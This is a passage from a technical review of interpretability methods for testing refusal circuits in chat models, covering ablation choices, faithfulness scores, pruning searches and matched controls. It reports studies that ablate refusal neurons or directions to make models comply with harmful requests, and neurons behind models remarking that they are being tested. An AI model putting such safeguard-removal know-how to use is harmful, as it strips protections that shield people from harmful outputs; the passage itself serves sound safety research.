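Refusal neurons aren't a random sample, but the way Herring and colleagues choose them makes the test more likely to fail. They exclude neurons that rank among the most active on at least 80% of varied prompts, because such neurons don't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. That makes sense for finding the cause of refusal, but it puts the excluded neurons in the complement, and those may well be the ones the model can't run without. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine weights that produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 texts they tried.

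Mean ablation would preserve these spikes if it used a separate average for each position, because the spikes hardly change from one text to another and tend to occur at fixed positions. A single average over all positions would flatten them and add a little of each spike to every token.

### No average is neutral

For verb agreement, the sentence templates gave the average an obvious source. Requests to a chatbot offer nothing so convenient.

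Replacing activations with their average over harmful requests keeps the refusal signal. Suppose a neuron outside the circuit has an activation of 8 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. The average fixes it at 8, so the model may refuse even without the circuit. The fully ablated model would then refuse about as often as the intact one, leaving almost no gap for the faithfulness ratio to measure.

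An average over general text, such as encyclopedia articles and web pages, largely removes that signal. It also removes what harmful and harmless requests have in common, because most of this text doesn't ask an assistant for anything. The ablated model may no longer represent that there is a request, so it would have nothing to refuse.

A half-and-half mix of harmful and harmless requests would fix the neuron at 4, which may be a value it takes on neither kind. If later layers trigger a refusal when the neuron is above 3, the ablated model will refuse even harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe. If they need more than 5, it may refuse nothing. The result then depends much more on the threshold than on the circuit being tested.

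The tokens also have to line up. The arithmetic study averages separately at each token position, which works because its prompts share a layout. Freely worded requests don't, so an average at the seventh token would mix verbs, nouns and punctuation. Even with deliberately paired requests, Seth and colleagues had to drop 69 of 334 pairs because the two requests differed in length.

The same problem arises in the reply. To ablate neurons at its tenth token, the experimenter replaces their activations with an average taken at the tenth token of some set of replies. If those replies are refusals, the average may encode the continuation of "I can't help with". If they are helpful answers, it may push the model to continue an answer it never began. The experimenter has to choose a set before knowing which kind of reply the circuit would produce.

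Optimal ablation, which searches for the least harmful constant, doesn't fully solve this. Li and Janson note that every possible value of a component may convey at least weak information to the rest of the model.

Replacement values from a closely matched harmless request avoid much of the trouble, since they come from a real and similar input. With this method, Seth and colleagues' circuit kept 85% of the gap. But most of the model still works almost normally, so the result concerns what differs between the two requests and doesn't show whether the circuit could produce a refusal alone.

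### Broken text can count as refusal

If the experimenter settles on an average and the ablated model writes nonsense, a refusal scorer will still return a number. When Herring and colleagues added a vector to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-72B, the keyword scorer counted 98% of the repetitive replies as refusals. They measured text quality as 1 minus the share of repeated word sequences.

That model's quality score was 0.41. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 0.41 after the same treatment, but the keyword scorer counted only 5.1% of its replies as refusals, compared with 82.8% when it was intact. Presumably the first model got stuck on a phrase from the keyword list and Qwen2.5-7B got stuck on something else.

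The quality score doesn't catch every failure, since a string of random words with no repeats would get a perfect 1. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the scorer counted 100% of the replies as refusals, which Herring and colleagues describe as another result of degenerate text. Yet the quality score was 0.89, not far below the 0.98 that the same model got with their own method.

These models had a vector added and no neurons ablated, but a keyword scorer uses only the text, so it would make the same mistakes on an ablated model. It would also count an empty reply, like those of the damaged LLaVA, as compliance. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) also detected refusals by matching phrases, but separately checked whether the text was coherent.

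First-token scores can also mislead. If an ablated model gives each of 128,000 tokens the same probability, and "I" is the only refusal opening, the score that Arditi and colleagues use is about −11.8, which looks like near-certain compliance. The score that Liu and colleagues use, a difference between average logits, would be 0. That is more sensible, because the model has no tendency either way, but a working model evenly balanced between refusing and answering could also score 0.

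Refusal rates can also fall because of damage that is not specific to refusal. Eswar and colleagues removed 2% of the rows of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, chosen at random within each layer. A trained classifier counted about 49% of the intact model's replies to hateful requests as refusals, compared with an average of 27% after the removal.

A judge model that can label replies as unusable would reveal the problem but wouldn't fix the test. If 97 of 100 replies are unusable, the refusal rate among the other three is very weak evidence about the circuit.

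### A faithfulness score of 5

The scorer's errors become more serious when they enter the faithfulness ratio. The formula from Arora and colleagues uses the fully ablated model as its zero point, which makes sense only if that model shows little or none of the behaviour.

Suppose the intact model refuses 90% of harmful requests. The fully ablated model writes gibberish, which the scorer counts as refusal every time. With only the circuit working, the scorer counts half of the replies as refusals. Then:

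Faithfulness = (0.50 − 1.00) / (0.90 − 1.00) = −0.50 / −0.10 = 5

A perfect circuit should score 1, so a score of 5 can't be the share of the behaviour that survives. The scale is reversed because the fully ablated model appears to refuse more than the intact one. The fewer refusals the circuit leaves, the higher it scores, and a circuit that left none would score 10. Software that caps faithfulness at 1 would report either result as perfect.

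Scores above 1 can be legitimate. In *Sparse Transformer*, they occur when the neurons outside the circuit suppress the right word on balance, so ablating them makes the word more likely than in the full model. That can't be the reason here, because the refusal rate fell from 0.90 to 0.50.

The ratio is also sensitive to the fully ablated model's score. If the scorer had counted 89% of the gibberish as refusals instead of 100%, faithfulness would be (0.50 − 0.89) / (0.90 − 0.89) = −39. With 100 test requests, a refusal rate of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. The software from Seth and colleagues marks the ratio as invalid when the gap is close to zero or has the wrong sign.

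Perhaps more often, every heavily ablated model would produce the same sort of gibberish. The next table, again with invented numbers, shows the results in that case from two scorers, one that counts broken text as refusal and one that counts it as compliance.

| What keeps working | Refusal rate, broken text counted as refusal | Faithfulness | Refusal rate, broken text counted as compliance | Faithfulness |
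|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| True refusal circuit | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Random neurons, same number | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| No neurons | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

Neither the refusal rate nor faithfulness is evidence here about what causes refusal in the intact model, because the true circuit, the random neurons and a model with no working neurons all get the same results with each scorer. An experimenter who looked only at the refusal rate would conclude from the first scorer that the true circuit is sufficient for refusal, and from the second that it contributes nothing. Faithfulness is 0 with both scorers, which could wrongly suggest that the circuit plays no part in refusal.

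## Small circuits that pass the test without being the mechanism

Complement ablation can also make the opposite error, passing a circuit that the intact model doesn't rely on. The risk is greatest when a computer search chooses which components to keep. The search looks for any set that gives the right answer with everything else ablated, whether or not the model normally uses that set to get its answer. There are a huge number of possible sets. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and the number of ways to pick 459 of them has more than 1,500 digits.

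### Pruning weight-sparse models

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, uses such a search on models built to be easy to understand. In an ordinary model, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron connects to the whole residual stream. The researchers trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and each neuron connects to just a few coordinates of the residual stream.

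They then looked for circuits on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuits are made of nodes, each of which is a single neuron, one coordinate inside an attention head, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node has an on-off switch, and an optimiser adjusts all the switches together to reduce both the task error and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that are off are held at their average activation over the training data.

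This search found much smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by estimated importance did. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Ablating only the circuits severely damaged performance, so they passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

The paper argues that mean ablation can put the model in unnatural states, which should hurt performance much more often than they help. That is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but a search over circuits can pick out the rare cases where an unnatural state helps.

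### A circuit for a nonsense task

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the main results, then looked for small circuits that pass the test without being the mechanism. The replication used models trained on simple stories. In one task, the model was given the start of a sentence, consisting of "when", a name and an action, and had to continue with "he" or "she". A circuit of about 10 nodes could do this.

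The researcher then changed the answers so that the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, neither of which makes sense in context. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. That is three times as many nodes as the real task needed, which is somewhat reassuring, but it is still very few. Finding a small circuit that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the intact model performs it.

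Circuits for the real tasks had problems too. In the intact model, one attention head concentrates on the name when the model is about to write the pronoun. In the pruned model, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words, because the search had removed every node that controls where it attends. The circuit still worked without this step for finding the name, because the nodes it kept were active almost only on names.

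Pruning changed what some nodes do, so studying them in the pruned model would give a wrong account of their role in the intact one. One node responded to male names in the intact model but to female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the intact model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question.

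The random starting point of the search also mattered. In a third task, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The sentences used for pruning always paired people of opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer: match the first person's gender, or choose the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The intact model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule.

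Out of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit with a low enough error on the original sentences. Many of those circuits followed the second rule and got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong.

Normalisation explains part of this. It magnifies whatever pruning leaves in the residual stream, so a few nodes that push weakly towards the right answer can determine the model's answer. When the researcher held the normalisation scale at its value in the intact model, reaching the same error took much larger circuits. These circuits generalised better to same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so holding the scale fixed doesn't solve the problem.

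The replication doesn't directly refute OpenAI's circuits. It mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it required around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The criticism also applies to the pruning method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is useful.

### Components that cancel

One commenter on the replication proposed another explanation, that a search can ablate components that each matter a great deal, as long as their effects cancel out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes the same possibility for two components that push the output in opposite directions.

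Suppose three components contribute to a score that is positive when the model gives the right answer. A adds 3, B adds 5 and C subtracts 5.

| Ablated | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| B and C | 3 |
| A | 0 |
| B | −2 |
| C | 8 |
| A, B and C | 0 |

If the proposed circuit is A, its faithfulness is (3 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 1 and its completeness is (0 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 0. Both scores are perfect, but ablating B alone makes the model give the wrong answer.

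If B and C cancel on every input, leaving them out of the explanation does little harm. But if C subtracts only 1 on another input, the intact model scores 7 there and the circuit still scores 3. A test set without such inputs won't reveal the difference.

With more components, a search can find a small circuit that produces an answer the intact model would never give. Suppose four components contribute 4, −3, 2 and −5 to the score for a nonsense word. The total is −2, so the intact model writes something else. Keeping only the first and third components raises the score to 6, which can be enough to make the model write the nonsense word.

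### Averages that contain the answer

A circuit can also pass because the replacement values reveal the answer. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) found an extreme case in flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. Flyvis has about 45,000 neurons, wired according to a map of the real brain, and learned to estimate motion in video. Dhawan sorted its connections into 604 classes by the types of cell they join, then searched for small sets of classes that could detect motion with all the others ablated.

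The test used eight clips of moving stripes. To pass, a set of classes had to match the full model on at least six clips, with a direction within 45 degrees of the full model's and a strength between half and double the full model's. The test also limited overall activity. The search added one class to the set at a time.

When the ablated connections carried no signal, no set of up to 60 classes passed in any of ten trained versions of flyvis. When they carried their average signal over the same clip, sets passed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median size of only 4.5 classes. Just 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The other 13 could not carry information from the eye to the output, so any information about the motion in the output had to come from the averages. The averages contain this information because a connection that is more active when the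 stripes move right has a higher average on a clip of stripes moving right.

The averages Arora and colleagues used for verb agreement can't leak in this way, because they don't depend on the input being tested. For his main tests of single connections, Dhawan switched to averages from clips with motion in directions other than the one being tested.

A looser threshold also let bad circuits pass. When a set only had to produce more than 80% of the full model's output on one clip, the search found sets of 2 to 8 classes that passed. On the eight-clip test, the same sets matched the full model on at most two clips.

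### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

A flawed score might still be good enough for choosing between two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by running four search methods 30 times each on 14 tasks, which produced 1,680 circuits. Four of the tasks, including Mary and John, use ordinary trained language models. The other ten use small models that researchers built around a known circuit.

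Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of the same size, from the same task and method. Their faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit's probabilities match those of the intact model on 100 prompts. They then used 100 new prompts and resample ablation to check how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. For one task, which involves comparing years, they counted valid answers instead. The score misranks a pair if the circuit with the better score does worse on the new prompts.

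The table shows how often this happened on the four tasks with ordinary language models. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that seem unimportant. EAP estimates the effect of every connection from a gradient, and EAP-IG averages several gradients. Edge-SP trains a switch for each connection, much as OpenAI's method does for nodes.

| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
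|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

A coin toss would misrank at most half of the pairs, so zero ablation is not much better than guessing here. In most of the mistakes under resample ablation, the preferred circuit agreed with the intact model on only 1 or 2 percentage points fewer answers than the alternative. Under zero ablation, the average loss in agreement for Edge-SP was almost 12 points.

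The score also fails on circuits that were not found by a search. Geng and colleagues made new circuits by swapping random components in and out of published ones. On the year-comparison task, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs of these circuits, and the circuit it ranked higher did worse by 25.5 points on average.

To find out why, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals in the connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the wrong preference, both initially and on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, which made a success easier to find, but most of the successes are unlikely to be luck because they were repeated on new prompts. The signals that had replaced the intact model's signals evidently contributed to the errors.

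The misranking rates are harder to interpret because Geng and colleagues check the circuits by their answers under resample ablation, which is itself a form of complement ablation. As they acknowledge, a circuit can pass this check without being the actual mechanism. In the resample column, the score and the check use the same ablation method, so they can disagree only because they measure different things on different prompts. The higher rates for mean and zero ablation are better evidence that the replacement values distort the score.

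### Ablating random or adversarial parts

Standard complement ablation tests a circuit under one condition, with everything else fully off. One proposed fix requires the circuit to work under many conditions, with different parts of the rest of the model weakened by different amounts.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) does this by multiplying each part of the model by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

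where *g* is the part's importance for the current input, from 0 to 1, and *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. One with an importance of 0 gets a random strength, and the output should stay the same whatever that strength is.

This exposes the cancellation in the earlier example. If the circuit contains only A, and the random strengths are 0.2 for B and 0.9 for C, the score is 3 + 1 − 4.5 = −0.5, so the model gives the wrong answer. The circuit can't pass reliably unless it also includes B and C.

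Parameter decomposition divides a model into pieces of weight matrices instead of neurons. It rewrites each matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, trained so that only a few matter for any one input. Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary, an optimiser that sets the strengths of the supposedly unimportant pieces to do as much damage as possible. They used this method on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

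After "The princess lost", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues used two methods to search for circuits behind this prediction and tested both circuits under three kinds of ablation.

| Conditions used in the search | Pieces in the circuit | Complement fully ablated | Random strengths | Adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement fully ablated | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
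| Random and adversarial strengths | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit does better than the intact model on the ordinary test but fails badly against the adversary. It contains pieces that promote "her" but lacks the ones that suppress competing predictions, which it doesn't need when everything that produces those predictions is turned off. Searching with only random strengths didn't prevent this problem, since it also produced a small circuit, with 14 pieces, that failed just as badly against the adversary.

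A second example, which includes a comparison with the intact model, helps show whether the adversary reveals missing pieces or merely breaks the model. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed a group of attention pieces in an early layer from the intact model, the probability fell to 0.015. They then removed the same group from a 158-piece circuit. With the complement fully ablated, the probability stayed at about 1, as if the group did nothing. With adversarial ablation strengths, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the intact model.

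It is hard to decide how strong the adversary should be. Pieces that play no real part on an input still have tiny random effects, and a strong enough adversary can add these up until they change the output. Making it use the same ablation strengths for a whole batch of inputs limits this, since it can't tailor the damage to each one. Even with that restriction, the KL divergence between the outputs of the decomposed model and the original (0 when two sets of probabilities are identical) rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation to 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how strong to make the adversary, but they suggest asking for robustness to the ablations researchers would realistically want to perform.

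### Do these problems affect refusal circuits?

None of these experiments involved refusal, so applying their findings to it is an inference. That inference is strongest for circuits that are found by a search and only have to produce one word. The mask that Seth and colleagues trained on yes-or-no answers is an example, and it too did slightly better than the intact model. A similar search for refusal could also produce a circuit that relies on a shortcut, such as detecting words that happen to appear only in the harmful requests.

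Cancellation is less of a worry for the neurons that Herring and colleagues found. They ranked neurons by how differently each one responds to harmful and harmless requests. They did not search for a set that still produces refusals when the rest of the model is ablated, so their procedure does not favour sets that work only under ablation.

Averages taken over harmful requests preserve the refusal signal, so they could affect the test of any refusal circuit, however the experimenter chose it. Dhawan's check for a path from input to output wouldn't detect this problem in a language model if the attention heads and residual stream were still running, because every neuron would then lie on such a path.

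The misranking rates come from tasks with answers of one to three tokens, so they can't serve as estimates for refusal. An adversary would also be hard to use on a large chat model, because one free to weaken 99.9% of the neurons would presumably make the text incoherent whatever the circuit was. Even the small random ablations that Eswar and colleagues tried made refusals much rarer, so almost any small refusal circuit would look incomplete under an adversarial test.

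## Removing the small component and comparing with matched controls

The simplest alternative is to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. If a few hundred neurons cause refusal, the model should refuse less often without them, but still write fluently and do other tasks as well as before. About 99.9% of the neurons keep working, so the model can still read the request and write a reply.

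Removing the neurons tests whether they are necessary for refusal. A fall in refusals shows that they contribute to refusing, but not what they contribute. Refusals could fall by the same amount whether the neurons recognise harm or only help write the word "Sorry".

### Ablating 0.1% of the neurons in eight chat models

Herring and colleagues ran this test on eight chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. To choose the neurons, they gave each model harmful and harmless requests and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token. They then computed, for each neuron *j*:

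δ*j* = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

The researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences in either direction, excluding those that are highly active on almost any text. They set the selected neurons to zero, had each model reply to 100 harmful requests from a public test set, and counted the refusals with a keyword classifier. The paper gives two sets of results, which differ in how many sample requests the researchers used to choose the neurons.

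| Chat model | Larger sample: intact | Larger sample: ablated | Smaller sample: intact | Smaller sample: ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 34% | 43.4% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% | 47% | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 34% | 88.9% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86% | 18% | 72.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93% | 12% | 97.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90% | 58% | 92.9% | 34.3% |
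| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% | 2% | 82.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 8% | 65.7% | 5.1% |

Refusals fell in every model both times. The paper's headline figure is a reduction of over 50%, which holds for six of the eight models when the larger sample is used. In the other two, refusals fell by 44% (Llama 3.2 3B) and 36% (Qwen2.5 3B).

The two "intact" columns should be about the same, but Llama 3.2 1B refused 90% of requests in one and 43.4% in the other. Herring and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller sample, but the choice of neurons can't affect a model in which nothing is ablated. Something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt format or the way the models generated their replies. The drops in refusal within each set are probably still meaningful, but comparing one set with the other would be unwise.

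To check for side effects, the researchers gave the ablated models 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their average accuracy stayed within one point of that of the intact models, and every ablated model kept a text quality score above 0.96.

Neither check is very demanding. The quality score detects only repetition, so a model could pass both even if its written answers had become confused or evasive.

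### Fewer refusals without much more harmful help

Herring and colleagues also had a judge model score the replies with StrongREJECT, a set of grading instructions in which 0 means refusal and 1 means full compliance. Scores rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models. In the larger-sample results, refusals fell by an average of 67 points for Qwen and 54 for Llama.

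If every lost refusal had become a full answer, the judge's scores should have risen by about as much as refusals fell. Even if the 6% means 6 points on a 100-point scale, the rise is only a ninth of the fall in refusals for Llama. Most of the lost refusals in those models must have become something else, such as warnings, vague advice or useless answers. Liu and colleagues similarly found that ablating fifty neurons in another model removed the stock refusal but left warnings about harm.

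Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the comparison more directly in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, a study of ten models that take both images and text. They ablated an average of 88 neurons per model and counted refusals with both keywords and a judge model. On 200 text requests, the keyword count for Gemma 4 31B fell by 23.5 points, but the judge's count fell by only 2. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the counts fell by 22.5 and 21 points. Ablation seems to have changed mostly the wording of Gemma's responses, but for Qwen it seems to have changed whether the model refused.

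The result also depends on which requests are used. On another set of 472 requests, the drop in the judge's count for Gemma was 97% as large as the drop in the keyword count. A keyword score alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether a set of neurons controls the decision to refuse or only the usual phrasing of a refusal.

### Base models and amplified neurons

Herring and colleagues repeated the procedure on the base version of each model. They found neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, but concluded that ablating them caused no meaningful change in refusal. On their account, base models can already tell the two kinds of request apart, and chat training connects this ability to refusing.

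The base and chat versions of a model have these neurons in similar layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the last three layers contain 82% of the base model's top 200 and 87% of the chat model's, although the two sets share only 17 neurons. This location isn't specific to refusal, because the neurons that the same method picks for capital cities and verb agreement are also concentrated there.

The ranking method may contribute to this, since ranking neurons by raw difference tends to place those with large activations higher. Suppose one neuron averages 10 on harmful requests and 8 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 5. Another averages 1.0 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first has the larger raw difference, 2 against 0.8, but the second separates the two kinds of request far better. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each difference by the standard deviation,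 which gives 0.4 for the first neuron and 4 for the second.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that base models rarely refuse. Six of the eight refused less than 15% of the requests, so their rates could not fall much. Qwen2.5 72B refused most often, and its rate fell from 35.4% to 21.2%, a 40% relative drop. It seems too strong to say that nothing meaningful changed in that model.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, reached the opposite conclusion about base models. They trained a mask to split the outputs of the MLPs' weight matrices into a small circuit that refuses harmful requests and a complement that complies with them. Ablating the circuit, less than 1% of these outputs, left refusal rates of 0 to 0.63% in three base models. One was Qwen2.5 7B, whose refusal rate fell only from 20.2% to 16.2% in Herring and colleagues' experiment. The two teams used different requests,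 and Yu and colleagues ablated more of the model, but the *SafeEvo* result suggests that ranking neurons by activation difference can miss components that refusal depends on.

The same paper includes a complement test that succeeds. With more than 99% of the MLP outputs set to zero and the attention heads still running, the circuits refused 100% of a new set of harmful requests, while the intact Llama 3 8B refused only 48%. This shows that the model can refuse with almost all of its MLP outputs removed, if a search selects the remaining ones for producing refusals.

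It is much weaker evidence about how the intact model refuses. The training rewarded the circuit for refusing harmful requests but not for answering harmless ones, so a circuit that gave the same refusal to every request would also score 100%. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on one model, any two of the resulting circuits shared, on average, only 26% of the units that appeared in at least one of them.

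Herring and colleagues also amplified the neurons they had identified by doubling their activations. The chat version of Llama 3.2 1B then refused a question about lock picking more firmly, while Qwen2.5 3B began repeating itself. The base models still didn't refuse. These are single examples, so they illustrate the idea more than they test it. Nous Research acknowledges that amplification harms the text while ablation apparently doesn't, and says the reason is an open question.

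### What a matched control adds

Damaging a model can by itself make it refuse less often, as happened when Eswar and colleagues removed random rows from Llama 3.1 8B's weight matrices. A drop in refusals after ablating refusal neurons is therefore hard to interpret without testing a matched control (a random set of the same number and type of components), which Herring and colleagues did not do.

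Their largest falls are unlikely to be due to general damage, since they ablated only 0.1% of the neurons and MMLU accuracy hardly changed. But a matched control would show how much of the fall is due to these particular neurons, especially in models such as Qwen2.5 3B, where the effect was smaller.

A measure from Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, builds the control into the score:

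Necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

For refusal, the refusal rate can replace accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B refused 90% of requests when intact and 34% with its refusal neurons ablated. If ablating the same number of random neurons had left the rate at 88%, necessity would be (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.90 = 0.60. If it had left the rate at 50%, necessity would be only 0.18, because random ablation would account for most of the drop.

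The control should also come from the same layers as the circuit. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) match the random neurons to the chosen ones in both number and layer. This matters for refusal because most of the neurons that Herring and colleagues chose are near the end of the model, where an ablation has fewer later layers to disturb.

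The control neurons would ideally also be about as active as those in the circuit. Setting a neuron to zero does almost nothing if its activation is nearly always close to zero, so a control full of such neurons would make any circuit of active ones look important.

Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal would make four chat models refuse hateful and criminal requests. Removing the rows they found raised refusal, but removing random rows from the same layers did not. Two ways of ranking the rows both worked, even though they chose mostly different rows. A set of rows can therefore outperform a random control without being the only set, or the main one, that affects refusal.

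A consistent ranking isn't enough either. Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama 3.1 8B by average activation, using 8 text samples and then 128, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.994. But removing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows raised perplexity to about 140,000, compared with 98 for a gradient-based ranking. Herring and colleagues rank by differences in activation rather than its size, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it does show that the neurons still have to be ablated even if the ranking gives the same ones every time.

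### Testing neurons one at a time

An experimenter can't tell from one control set how unusual a result is. Li and colleagues used 300 control neurons to estimate how much ablating a single neuron normally changes refusal. They selected up to 500 candidate neurons whose activations differed between harmful requests the model refused and safe ones it answered. They then fixed each candidate at its average activation on safe requests and measured the average drop in the probability of a refusal opening across 250 harmful requests.

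They did the same to the 300 controls, which they drew from layers in proportion to the number of candidates there. Each candidate got a score:

*Z* = (candidate's effect − average effect of the controls) / standard deviation of the controls' effects

A *Z* of 3 means the effect is three standard deviations above what is typical. The researchers converted these scores to p-values, which estimate how often a neuron with no special role would have an effect at least that large.

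If none of the 500 tested neurons mattered, about 25 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the confirmed neurons should be false positives on average. For a set of 88 neurons, that is at most four or five.

These error rates assume that the controls' effects follow a bell curve. That may be optimistic, since in some models a few neurons matter far more than the rest, and 300 controls would probably include none of them.

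Ablating all the confirmed neurons together lowered the refusal rate, as scored by the judge model, by 9 to 33 points on requests like those used to find the neurons, and by 2 to 21 points on a separate set. Perplexity, which is a better check on fluency than counting repeated phrases, changed by less than 8% in all ten models.

The controls apply only to single neurons, so they don't show how much refusal would fall after ablating 88 random neurons at once, which could do more damage than the individual effects suggest. The selection also relies on the opening of the reply, so it can favour neurons that control the first word. That may be why the keyword count fell so much more than the judge's count in some of these models.

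### Does the circuit belong to refusal?

A circuit can pass a test against random neurons because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani tested for this with six tasks, including addition, science questions and the Mary-and-John sentences, in five models with two to four billion parameters. They found a circuit for each task, then measured how much ablating each circuit hurt every task. For task A, the specificity gap is:

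Specificity gap = fall in accuracy on A after ablating A's circuit − average fall on A after ablating the other tasks' circuits

They did this once with circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs and once with circuits of neurons. The table shows the averages for the two methods they used to find the circuits, EAP-IG and relevance patching, with ablated activations set to zero.

| Circuit units | Search method | Necessity | Specificity gap |
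|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | Relevance patching | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The first row shows why a random control isn't enough. Ablating these circuits did far more damage than ablating random components, but ablating one task's circuit hurt another task almost as much as ablating that other task's own circuit. The contrast with neurons also holds under mean ablation, where the EAP-IG gap was 1.6 points for heads and MLPs and 36.1 for neurons.

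Overlap between the circuits explains much of this. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 14 MLPs (half of the model's total) and three attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the start-of-text marker, regardless of the task. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence that the shared components have general-purpose functions.

This favours testing refusal at the level of neurons, as Herring and colleagues do. They could have measured a specificity gap by ablating the sets of neurons they already had for capital cities and verb agreement and checking whether refusals fell. If ablating the refusal neurons lowered the refusal rate by 56 points, and ablating the other two sets lowered it by 6 and 10 points, an average of 8, the gap would be 56 − 8 = 48 points.

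Neuron circuits have a different weakness, in that the important neurons vary from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each prompt, then kept the neurons that appeared in at least half of the circuits for a task. With EAP-IG, these common neurons made up a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit.

The components common to a set of prompts may also be the wrong ones to ablate. Ablating the neurons common to the Mary-and-John prompts didn't lower accuracy. Li and Subramani investigated this in Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Ablating the 256 features common to the prompts again left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own most important features made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between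 prompts.

Refusal could work in a similar way. The neurons common to all refusals might produce the usual apology, while those that respond to fraud or weapons differ from one request to another. Averaging over many harmful requests would find the shared neurons more easily. This is speculation, but it would fit the cases where ablation removed stock phrases and left much of the caution in place.

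Specificity also depends on which other behaviours the experimenter checks. Feng and colleagues looked for neurons that lead reasoning models to write that they are probably being tested. Between 12.6% and 51.8% of replies originally contained such remarks, depending on the model and the test set. Fixing 5,000 such neurons at their usual values cut this share to at most 1.4%. Fixing matched random neurons had little effect, and accuracy on general benchmarks didn't change.

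This result is clean by the standards so far, but in QwQ-32B the same intervention also reduced refusals, even in replies that never mentioned a test. The disappearance of remarks about tests explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. When Feng and colleagues let the neurons keep their effect along the refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals came back and the remarks stayed rare. The neurons chosen for their role in producing these remarks were therefore also contributing to refusal.

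Removing refusal neurons could have similar side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested models from two families, with and without their refusal direction, on decisions that gave them no reason to refuse. The original models refused none of the 10,800 decisions, but the altered models differed in how optimistic their decisions were and used fewer words that express uncertainty. Their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, so it is hard to explain the changes as models simply speaking more freely. The study tested the removal of a direction, not neurons, but if removing neurons causes similar changes, a multiple-choice test could easily miss them.

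### When other components compensate

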